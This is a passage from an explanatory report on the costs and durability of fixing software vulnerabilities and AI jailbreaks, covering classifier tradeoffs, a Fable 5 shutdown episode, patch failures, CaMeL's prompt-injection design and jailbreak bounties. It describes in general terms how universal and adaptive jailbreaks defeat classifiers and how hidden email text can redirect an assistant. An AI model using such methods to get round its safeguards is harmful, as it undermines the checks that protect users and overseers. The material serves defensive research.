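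Reports seem more likely to get fixed if someone checks them before they are sent. Lbath and colleagues break down the same dashboard by reporting route and find that maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that an outside security firm had reviewed, and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Google's Project Zero, a team of expert researchers, got 93% of its reports fixed between 2019 and 2021. Bulk reports had a low fix rate even before language models. Linux kernel maintainers fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an older automated tester, within 90 days. These programmes cover different software and kinds of bugs, so the reporting route explains only some of the gap.

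A simplified version of the cost model in Pesoli and colleagues shows why cheaper discovery produces few extra fixes. The cost of one accepted fix is

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / *N*

where *G* is the cost of generating candidate findings, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing tests and patches, *T* of the maintainers' review and release work, and *N* is the number of real vulnerabilities among the candidates. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidates for $20,000, and checking them takes $100,000 of labour. Half are real. Preparing a patch costs $500 for each, and so does the maintainer's review. The total is $620,000, or $1,240 per fix. If generating candidates became free, each fix would still cost $1,200.

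AI can reduce the other terms as well, but the evidence on patches is mixed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, 2026) asked two leading models to patch six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every known route to an exploit without changing how the program behaved. They often covered only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. But OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for partners, had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes. The difference is partly because the six vulnerabilities were chosen for difficulty. A rollback rate also doesn't count incomplete patches if the software's owner never notices the remaining hole and so has no reason to undo the fix.

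The queue of unfixed bugs is shorter when whoever finds them also owns the code. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft have all shipped many times more fixes since they began scanning their own software. Likewise, a company that hosts a model can find a jailbreak, retrain a classifier and release it without relying on an outside volunteer.

### Living with a classifier

A fix to a hosted model reaches users almost instantly, so the half-life of delivery is close to zero. The developer has to test the fix beforehand because a bad classifier would reach every user at once, although the developer can also withdraw it quickly.

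Part of that testing is easy, because a developer can run a new classifier silently on live traffic and count how often it would have intervened. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.06%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer must compare about 860,000 requests under each version. A popular service handles that many in minutes or hours. Testing security takes longer, since real attacks are rare and the developer has to hire or simulate attackers. Tests of a new classifier will therefore tend to measure its burden on users much more precisely than its benefit.

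That burden can change a lot with a classifier's design. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The successor that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 lowered the share of traffic flagged from 0.38% to 0.05% and used about a fortieth of the computing power of a classifier that examines every exchange in full.

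Both refusal rates are low, but harmful requests are even rarer. Suppose 10 in every million requests are attacks and each system catches 95% of them.

| Per million requests | First generation (0.38%) | Successor (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | about 3,800 | about 500 |
| Attacks blocked | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless requests blocked per attack | 400 | 53 |

Now suppose a new jailbreak prompts the developer to tighten the classifier. False refusals rise by a tenth of a percentage point, and the share of attacks caught rises from 95% to 99%. Per million requests, the change blocks 1,000 more harmless ones and stops 0.4 more attacks, or 2,500 extra refusals for each extra attack stopped. If each false refusal costs $2, the fix is worthwhile when a successful attack does more than $5,000 of damage. If only one request in a million is an attack, rather than ten, the threshold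 is $50,000. A developer guarding against biological weapons should readily accept that tradeoff. For a jailbreak that gets routine help with debugging, the same fix would probably do more harm than good.

The average also doesn't show which users are refused. If all 1,000 extra refusals fall on 20,000 requests about code security, 5% of those requests fail, while users asking for recipes are unaffected. The people most affected would be programmers and security staff, including some who are trying to fix vulnerabilities.

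A developer can reduce the cost of a refusal by sending the blocked request to a weaker model. Anthropic does this with Fable 5, telling the user about the block and passing the request to Claude Opus 4.8. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much, a refusal that would have cost the user $2 costs 40 cents, not counting the irritation.

### Fable 5

The Fable 5 episode involved every stage at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Its twin, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5's classifiers were the main barrier between the public and the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so Anthropic gave them a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch.

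Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find some vulnerabilities and demonstrate an exploit for one. The government then issued an order on 12 June that covered both models, and Anthropic shut them off for everybody.

The government cited national security and the credibility of the partner behind the report. Anthropic at first called the suspension a misunderstanding, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. It later argued that Amazon's technique had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

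Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the help Amazon obtained was of little extra use to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about what someone more ambitious might have obtained the same way, and the public mostly has to take the company's word on that. The government also had to act before these tests were complete. It could reasonably worry about even a small weakness in the safeguards on a very capable model, but shutting out all foreign nationals was a drastic response to a report of this kind.

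The two sides then worked on the fix together. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. This suggests that officials cared a good deal about who had access. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" in the negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments.

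Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the old safeguards and the new ones, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the researchers judged both sets extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

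| Stage | React2Shell | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Making and testing | 4 days from report to release | Up to 18 days from the government's order, including talks and government tests |
| Delivery | Each owner installs the patch; over 165,000 addresses still vulnerable after 5 days | One day, with nothing for users to install |
| Service lost | Short interruptions that each owner can schedule | 19 days for nearly all users |
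| Lasting effect | Almost none on ordinary use | More harmless requests flagged in coding and debugging |

Anthropic has not published a rate for the extra false refusals, so nobody outside the company can work out whether the fix's benefit outweighs them. The benefit may have been small, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop a request, the new classifier mainly changes which model answers it.

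The largest cost came from the shutdown. React's developers could not turn off every website that used their code, so the sites stayed up and attackers broke into some of them. Anthropic could remove all risk from Fable 5 within hours, but only by also cutting off legitimate users. A 19-day outage makes sense for a grave flaw but is very expensive for a minor one, so the company and its partners began drafting a severity scale afterwards. Anthropic also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary defences once it has confirmed their severity.

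### Released weights

None of these measures works on a model whose weights are public, because the developer cannot withdraw the old version. An attacker running that version at home can keep using it for as long as they find it useful.

Open models also limit how long a fix to a hosted model stays useful. On twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models matched closed models' scores about eight months later. The gap can be shorter. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, appeared four months after Mythos Preview became available to partners. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 developed complete browser exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. A classifier that keeps attackers from using a hosted model's hacking skills therefore gives defenders roughly four to eight months to patch. After that, much of its benefit is gone, but it continues to refuse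 legitimate requests until the developer loosens it.

Developers who plan to release weights therefore have to do nearly all their testing before publishing them. A company that skips a month of tests on a hosted model can still fix the problems it missed later, at some cost. Once weights are published, later fixes won't reach the people who most want the unsafe version.

### Applications built on models

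Many products combine ordinary code with a model that writes database queries, runs tools or produces web pages. Developers can patch a flaw in the code around the model, but customers who run the product themselves have to install the patch. In that case, making the fix, delivering it and living with its effects can all be expensive.

Ma and colleagues studied 41 such flaws and found them harder to repair than ordinary flaws in similar AI software. The developers' patches changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for ordinary flaws. The median patch in both groups touched only one file, so the extra work was in making a larger change within that file. On average, AI coding agents repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, compared with about 37% of the ordinary ones.

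Computing was a small part of the cost. A successful repair cost between 7 cents and about $10, depending on the agent and model. A developer can afford many attempts at those prices, but someone still has to determine which one is right, and passing a security test is not enough to show that.

A fix in ordinary code can produce false refusals, as one of the failed repairs did. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, let a model write database queries, and a malicious query could create files on the server. An AI agent tried to fix this with a filter that rejected any query containing certain dangerous words, but it also rejected harmless queries, such as one with a column called "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database control that blocks the dangerous action itself and still allows normal reading.

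The developers' version barely affects ordinary users because the database can identify exactly which action a query would perform. Developers also don't have to guess how an attacker will word the query. Where an application has a boundary like this, its developer can make a fix with a running cost as low as a software patch's, even though the application uses a model.

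## How long a fix lasts

A fix saves money only while it keeps working. Fix durability is how long a fix keeps blocking the kind of attack that prompted it, and how much that attack can vary before it gets through. A fix can fail in three ways. An attacker may find a variant, which is another route to the same weakness that the fix doesn't cover. A later version of the product may undo the fix, which programmers call a regression. Or attackers may adapt by studying the fix and designing an attack to get past it.

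Broader repairs stop variants of an attack, and rerunning old attacks on every new release should catch regressions. Adaptation is harder to prevent because attackers respond to each new defense.

Poor durability matters most for fixes with a running cost. The classifier in an earlier example saved 9 cents per use and cost 2 cents in false refusals. If attackers gradually find ways past it, so that the saving halves every *h* days, the saving falls to the level of the cost after

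*h* × log₂(9 / 2) ≈ 2.2 × *h*

days. With a half-life of four weeks, that is about two months. The developer should then retrain the classifier or loosen it, as long as loosening it would not give attackers an easier method than the ones they already use. A software patch that decayed at the same rate would still be worth keeping, because it costs users almost nothing.

### Patches that do not hold

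React's patch kept blocking the original attack, but some patches do worse. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined about 4,000 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and found that developers had changed the code more than once for 22% of the vulnerabilities. Excluding single repairs that developers had split up and finished within a day leaves 440 vulnerabilities, or 14.2% of the total.

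Li and Paxson checked 50 of the 440 by hand. In 26 cases the first fix was incomplete, and in 17 it had introduced a new error (four fixes did both). They applied those shares to the 14.2% to estimate that about 7% of security fixes are incomplete and about 5% introduce a new error. Because they checked only 50 cases, the true share of incomplete fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 9%. The 7% estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high, since their search found a second fix only if the developer had mentioned the first one or its CVE number.

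Developers took a median of 181.5 days to complete an incomplete fix and 33 days to correct a harmful one. Users probably notice a broken program much sooner than a vulnerability that is only partly fixed.

Incomplete fixes often have mundane causes. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 26 cases from the Linux kernel in work they finished in 2022. Some developers treated the symptom of a crash and missed its cause. Others repaired one part of the kernel but overlooked similar code elsewhere. For example, they corrected an error in several file systems but left it in another. One developer's typo cleared the wrong variable, causing a leak that went unnoticed for 1,564 days.

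Most of the 26 incomplete fixes were discovered within 50 to 200 days. The yearly number fell after 2010, but there had been less time to discover the latest ones. Liu and colleagues found two more incomplete fixes by searching the kernel for code resembling flaws that developers had already repaired.

Attackers look for these gaps too. Maddie Stone, then at Google's Project Zero, compared zero-days that attackers were known to have exploited with flaws that were already public. Stone's figures come from *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), a mid-year update (2022), and *The ups and downs of 0-days* (2023).

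| Period | Exploited zero-days | Variants of known flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

More than a fifth of the zero-days in 2022 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021. In the worst case that Stone describes, one group used the same method to exploit four closely related flaws in Internet Explorer over about two years. One of Microsoft's patches did not stop the original demonstration, which kept working until a second patch two months later. Developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 but undid the fix in 2016, and by 2022 attackers were exploiting the flaw.

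Stone started from successful attacks and looked back for a related flaw, so the 41% is not the share of patches that fail. Li and Paxson's 7% is closer to a failure rate, because they started from patches and checked whether each needed a second repair. Stone's figures show how useful bad patches are to attackers, who can reuse what they already know about a flaw and may need to change only a line or two of code.

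Stone calls a patch complete if it stops every way of exploiting the flaw and covers every place where the flaw occurs. For most software flaws, an engineer who understands the cause can at least work towards that standard, but someone fixing a jailbreak has no list of places to check.

### Blocking a prompt, a technique or a subject

A developer can aim a jailbreak fix at one prompt, at the technique behind it, or at a class of harmful content regardless of technique. Broader fixes should last longer, but they interfere more with legitimate use.

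| What the fix blocks | What can still get through | Who bears the false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The same idea in other words | Almost nobody |
| A technique | The same request by another technique | People whose harmless prompts resemble the technique, such as novelists |
| A class of content | Requests that hide their subject, and other subjects | People who work in that field |

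Fixes to single prompts seem to be common and short-lived. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public jailbreaks for FAR.AI's leaderboard. They expected exact copies to work less well because developers patch prompts that circulate widely, but they did not measure how fast copies stop working. They think the underlying mechanisms carry over to new prompts. With new wording, those mechanisms still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that developers can block many mechanisms too, at least in static attacks.

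Two versions of Grok allow a rare before-and-after comparison. Timm and colleagues' expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more, and random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall. SpaceXAI may have strengthened a screen for biological content without doing much to block the jailbreak techniques themselves.

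If so, the fix should also hold against some techniques nobody has thought of yet, but only for biology. The zero is a little less reassuring because FAR.AI's automated graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, more than in any other domain. But they graded both versions, so missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

A fix can also disappear between versions. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested three Anthropic models with a method that rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive. The method worked on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Fable 5 and 7.63% to Fable 5.1. Other improvements lasted. Opus 4.8 was relatively weak at resisting requests about exploit development and ransomware, while success rates on those topics were close to zero for both Fable models.

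This looks like a regression in one kind of resistance, but the change of attacking model may explain part of it. A model that writes better prompts might gain the most in an attack that allows only one try. Running both attacking models against both versions of Fable would have shown how much of the apparent regression came from the change of attacker.

### Repairing quickly

By 2024, people were publicly breaking new jailbreak defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will get through and focusing on blocking each kind soon after it appears.

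Peng and colleagues tested the idea with six attack techniques and three models of the time, each behind a classifier that screened its inputs. The defender saw one or a few successful attacks for each technique. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times per technique to imitate them, applying the same approach to other harmful requests, and the defender used the results to update the safeguard. The researchers measured how often new attacks succeeded, both in the original form and in altered versions the defender had not seen, and counted how many ordinary chatbot queries the updated system refused.

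The best of five methods retrained the classifier on the imitations. After one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of attacks in the original form by 99.6% and of the altered versions by 93.6%. In the simple search model used earlier, a working attack would become about 250 times as expensive to find in the original form, but only about 16 times as expensive in an altered form. Altering the technique therefore removes most of the expense that the fix adds.

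The attacks' success rate, averaged over original and altered versions, was 12% when the classifier trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% when it had the full set of imitations. Another method, in which a language model wrote rules for matching suspicious text, also did well against the original attacks but lost much more of its effect when the attacks changed.

False refusals rose only slightly, but that result may be optimistic, because Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals steady and drew the harmless queries for training and testing from the same collection. The researchers also created the altered attacks themselves by varying the same six techniques, so the 93.6% is little evidence of how well the defense would work against techniques the defender has never seen. Nobody appears to have published a replication on current models.

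A fast response also has limits as a defence, because an attacker has to succeed before the defender has an example to learn from. Peng and colleagues think the approach is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where one answer could do serious harm.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They are probably right about the first fix, but Google's description fits the ongoing work of keeping up with new attacks.

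The closest thing to a long-term record of that work is *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025). They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. Much of the sequence is simulated. They took jailbreaks from a website where users voted on them, and assumed that people would copy whichever were popular or rising fast.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Someone trying jailbreaks at random would then need about 18 attempts to get one past it, down from 500. Retraining the detector every week prevented most of the decline. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for one that was never retrained.

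Weekly retraining was cheap because it needed no human labels after the first month. Piet and colleagues retrained the detector on its own labels for each week's prompts, treating those labels as correct. This worked because new jailbreaks mostly resembled recent ones. For sudden changes, they built a separate monitor that checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to comply with other requests known to be harmful. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector did not.

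Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so their results reflect general changes in jailbreaks over time, not attempts to evade the detector. Such adaptation can be far more damaging. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them over 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Results from a fixed set of attacks, including Anthropic's 99% figure for the new Fable 5 classifier, are therefore closer to a best case.

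### Removing a whole class of flaws

Software engineers sometimes escape this cycle by preventing a whole class of flaw. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory, and other checks stop a running program before it reads or writes outside its allotted memory. Buffer overflows largely disappear, and attackers cannot bring them back by rewording their input. The main drawback is that old code has to be rewritten. Programmers can also switch off some of the protection where they need to.

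Such fixes last well, but programmers adopt them slowly. Memory-safe languages have existed for decades, yet memory errors accounted for about 35% of the 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, according to Charrier and colleagues. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection wherever programmers use them, but SQL injection and command injection, a similar flaw, were still common among the zero-days affecting companies' internet-facing equipment.

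Attackers also move to whatever a fix does not cover. Browsers accounted for under 10% of exploited zero-days in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening works, though they add that attackers may also have become better at hiding. Modern browsers run web pages in a sandbox, which walls them off from the rest of the computer. Every sandbox escape they analysed for 2025 went through a component of the operating system or the hardware rather than a general flaw in the sandbox itself. This still helps defenders, because an exploit tied to one component works on fewer machines.

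For prompt injection, a comparable cure would have to supply the boundary between instructions and data that language models lack. CaMeL, a research design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tries to do this with ordinary software. The 2025 paper that introduced it, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, divides the work of an assistant as follows:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take.
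2. Another model, which has no access to tools, reads the emails or web pages and extracts the items the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each item came from, and checks a security policy before every action.

Say a user asks the assistant to send meeting notes to the person named in an email. Text that a stranger hid in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. The hidden text might still supply a false address. But the software records that the address came from an untrusted source, so the policy can block the message or ask the user to confirm it.

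This protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for assistants, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It works poorly when the plan depends on the untrusted text, as when a user says "do whatever this email asks". Somebody also has to write the policies, and users who face too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them. An injection can still make a summary false, because writing a summary breaks no rule about actions.

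The published version of CaMeL was a research prototype, and a company adopting it would need suitable policies for each of its tools. Within those limits, its protection should last much longer than a classifier's, because rewording an injection does not help an attacker if the software never relies on the wording. The remaining weaknesses are mistakes in the policies or in the software that enforces them, like the filter gaps that EchoLeak exploited, and engineers can find and patch those one at a time.

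This approach is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because CaMeL starts by trusting the user's request. In a prompt injection, the user and the developer both want the third party's instructions ignored, so a system can restrict text according to its source. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the harmful instruction comes from the source the system trusts.

Developers have some structural defenses against jailbreaks. They can check who a user is before offering the most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did by limiting Mythos 5 to trusted partners. They can keep a hacking agent inside a closed network, where it has no real targets. They can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, but this would hamper legitimate researchers and would be difficult for a skill like finding software flaws, which overlaps with ordinary programming.

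### Whether layered defences are getting better

Leading developers now combine several imperfect safeguards, and the combinations seem to work much better than the defences of early 2025, which is the best evidence against pessimism. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 or on the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both companies kept this level of resistance from one model to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that fixed disguises succeeded only 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and less often against Fable 5. Anthropic has also reduced both the computation its classifiers need and their false refusals, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more.

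Layers can make a defence more durable as well as stronger. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If attackers then learn to beat one safeguard half the time, one attack in 200 gets past all three, whereas half would get past that safeguard alone. The other two layers give the developer time to repair the weak one.

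Layering safeguards helps much less when the same disguise works against every layer. If half the attacks that get past the first safeguard also get past the other two, 5% succeed overall, fifty times as many as if the safeguards failed independently. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that monitor different things, including the input, the output, the model's reasoning and its internal activity. They compare this with designing aircraft to land safely after losing an engine.

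There are also reasons for caution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, even though FAR.AI's 1,500 variants had produced none. Adaptive search still succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests to the three Claude models. FAR.AI's leaderboard began in July 2026, so it has no 2025 results for comparison. The success rate in Gray Swan's contests hardly changed, from about 3.3% of attempts in spring 2025 to 2.8% in November 2026, but the contests tested different models, and attackers had another year and a half to improve.

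Copying a public jailbreak has probably become a poor way to attack the best-defended models. It is less clear whether skilled attackers who adapt their methods have fallen behind, because defences can improve without showing it in tests if attackers improve too, and weaker tests can make defences look better than they are.

### Measuring durability

A proper study would follow individual fixes over time. On the day a developer releases a fix, testers would record how well it works against several kinds of attack. They would repeat the tests after a week, a month, three months and six months, and on every new version of the model.

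| Test to repeat | What a rising success rate would show |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | A regression |
| New wordings of the same technique | Gaps that variants can use |
| The same technique on other harmful subjects | A fix tied too closely to one subject |
| Attackers with a fixed budget who can study the new safeguard | Adaptation |

Each round of testing should use both the original attacking model and the best one available at the time. If only the newer model does better than in earlier rounds, attackers have improved, but if the original does better too, the defence has probably weakened. Testers should keep some attacks secret so that the developer cannot train on them, and check whether successful jailbreaks still produce answers useful to an attacker. They also need to measure false refusals in every round, because a developer could otherwise make a fix look durable by steadily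 tightening the classifier.

The study would need about 2,300 independent attempts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the jailbreak success rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Near-copies of one prompt would not count as independent. Testers would also need to include fixes that were still working when the study ended, since averaging only the ones that failed would make fixes look less durable than they are.

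Piet and colleagues had to simulate part of their data because privacy rules prevent outsiders from seeing real user traffic. Developers already have that traffic, so they could silently run the old and new versions of a classifier on it, have people check a sample of the disagreements, and publish the rates without releasing any prompts.

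## Paying for flaws

To test whether a fix still works, a vendor needs people willing to attack it, and usually attracts them with money. Besides standing bounties, some vendors sponsor contests that run for a fixed period and pay the best attackers.

### What a vendor gets for its money

The most obvious return on a bounty is reports of flaws. It can also draw away people who would otherwise have exploited a flaw or sold it. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical study, treats both effects as a race to find a single flaw. In the simplest form of such a race, a searcher's chance of finding the flaw first is

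*e* / (*d* + *E*)

where *e* is the searcher's own effort, *E* is everybody's effort added together, and *d* is how hard the flaw is to find.

Suppose *d* is 20, and the vendor and one attacker each put in 10 units of effort. The attacker has a 25% chance of winning. If a bounty attracts an honest outsider who puts in 20 units, the attacker's chance falls to 17%. If the attacker instead decides to report the flaw for the reward, that chance falls to zero. The study therefore finds that a bounty can be worthwhile even when the hackers it attracts are inefficient searchers, provided enough of them might otherwise have attacked. It also finds that a bounty can make the remaining attackers work harder, although security still improves overall.

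The model has only one flaw, so it overstates the harm prevented when an attacker who loses the race can look for another.

A bounty can also show how hard a system is to break. In 2002, Stuart Schechter proposed that the market price of a flaw could measure a system's security. If a vendor offers *X* to anyone who breaks its system and nobody claims the money, breaking it probably costs more than *X*, since anyone who could do it for less could have claimed the bounty and made a profit.

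That inference assumes that skilled people know about the offer, are allowed to enter, have had enough time and cannot get a better price elsewhere. They also have to expect payment. If *C* is the cost of a search and *π* is the chance that it ends in a reward, a finder who cares only about money will search when

*π* × *X* > *C*

Suppose five equally good teams compete for a $25,000 prize, so each has at most a 20% chance of winning. If no team tries, we can infer only that a search costs more than $5,000. A vendor that interprets its rules narrowly lowers *π* further, which makes an unclaimed prize even weaker evidence about the system.

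### What software bounties have cost

Software bounties have been fairly cheap. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of rewards for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, or about $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or about $3,000 each. Outsiders reported 28% of the vulnerabilities listed as patched in Chrome and 24% of those listed as patched in Firefox.

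Mozilla's and Google's programmes each cost about $190,000 a year, which Finifter and colleagues judged a good deal compared with employing full-time researchers. Mozilla paid a flat rate, while Google usually paid little but offered a few very large rewards. Google got more than twice as many flaws for its money, perhaps because finders liked the chance of a large reward, though the two browsers also differed in how many flaws they had and how many people were looking for them. A vendor must also pay staff to check the reports that earn no reward.

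Rewards have grown since then. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reports that Google paid $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, an average of roughly $24,000 each. But more than 80% of the Forbes Global 500 still had no bounty programme in 2021.

Finding more flaws in the same product gets harder. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. A researcher's chance of finding another bug in a programme fell so fast that vendors could hardly raise rewards enough to make up for it. Researchers therefore had a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remained. Vendors gained from recruiting newcomers with different skills.

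A fall in reports may therefore mean only that the best finders have left for a newer target. The same problem with effort weakened the early studies of depletion. Each new AI model probably attracts finders much as a newly launched programme does, especially if retraining has brought back weaknesses that earlier fixes removed.

### When reports cost nothing to write

Bounties work badly when people can produce plausible reports at almost no cost. Suppose a programme pays $500 for a real flaw, and a language model can write a report for 10 cents that has a 1% chance of being right. Each report earns $5 on average, so it makes sense to send thousands, and the vendor has to read them all.

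curl ended its bounty in January 2026 for roughly this reason. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports had been real in earlier years but fewer than 5% were in 2025. If each report takes an hour to check and an hour of a maintainer's time is worth $75, the cost of checking rises from $500 per real flaw at the old rate to at least $1,500 at the new one. Volunteers were doing much of this work.

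Larger companies have also changed their rules. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, July 2026) describes how GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bounty into public and private schemes. A private scheme keeps out careless reporters but also excludes talented strangers. Another option is a deposit that the vendor returns only if the flaw is real. With a $10 deposit, the sender of the automated report in the example would lose about $5 on average, while someone with an even chance of being right would still expect to make about $245. But the deposit might deter newcomers who cannot judge their chances.

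Good AI-generated reports create a different problem. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that bounties depended on a scarcity of people who could find flaws, which AI has ended. It cites Anthropic's costs for Mythos Preview, whose thousand runs on OpenBSD's code cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50.

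The $50 figure is a poor guide to the cost of discovery because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If the $20,000 bought 40 findings, each cost $500, not including the cost of checking whether it was real or serious. That is still far less than many bounties pay. The group expects vendors to pay less for raw discovery and more for reports that come with a tested patch. This would help only if the patches are sound. In one test the group cites, even the best AI system produced a wrong patch that passed every automated check about 20% of the time.

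### Prizes for jailbreaks

OpenAI's first bug bounty, launched in 2023, excluded problems with model behaviour. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Later programmes partly avoided this difficulty by paying for a universal jailbreak, which they defined with a fixed list of questions. An entrant wins by getting the model to answer the whole list, so nobody has to count the flaws involved.

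| Programme | Top reward | What an entrant had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from August 2024, by invitation | $15,000 | Get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025, open to the public | $20,000 | Get detailed answers to eight questions on chemical weapons with one jailbreak |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Find a verified universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers |
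| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5, 2025 | $25,000 | Get answers to ten biological and chemical questions with one prompt |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Get answers to five biological questions with one prompt |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | $50,000 | Find a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge |

Anthropic announced its 2024 bounty as a test of safeguards it had not yet released. It reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of its classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. At $50 an hour, their time would have been worth over $150,000, ten times the top reward. The lack of a winner is therefore stronger evidence that the classifiers worked than the size of the reward suggests, because people worked for interest or reputation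 as well as money. However, they averaged only about 16 hours each, and one expert working on the problem for months may achieve more than 183 people starting from scratch.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an improved version for a week, and began offering prize money two days in. The 339 people who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Four entrants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another came close but had to feed the model parts of one answer.

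Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 because it rewarded all four winners. Averaged over the hours everyone spent, that is about $15 per hour, though nearly all of those hours were unpaid.

The second system was not necessarily weaker. At a constant rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, searchers would find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The public challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told entrants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in practice it could retrain them after studying accounts that kept triggering them.

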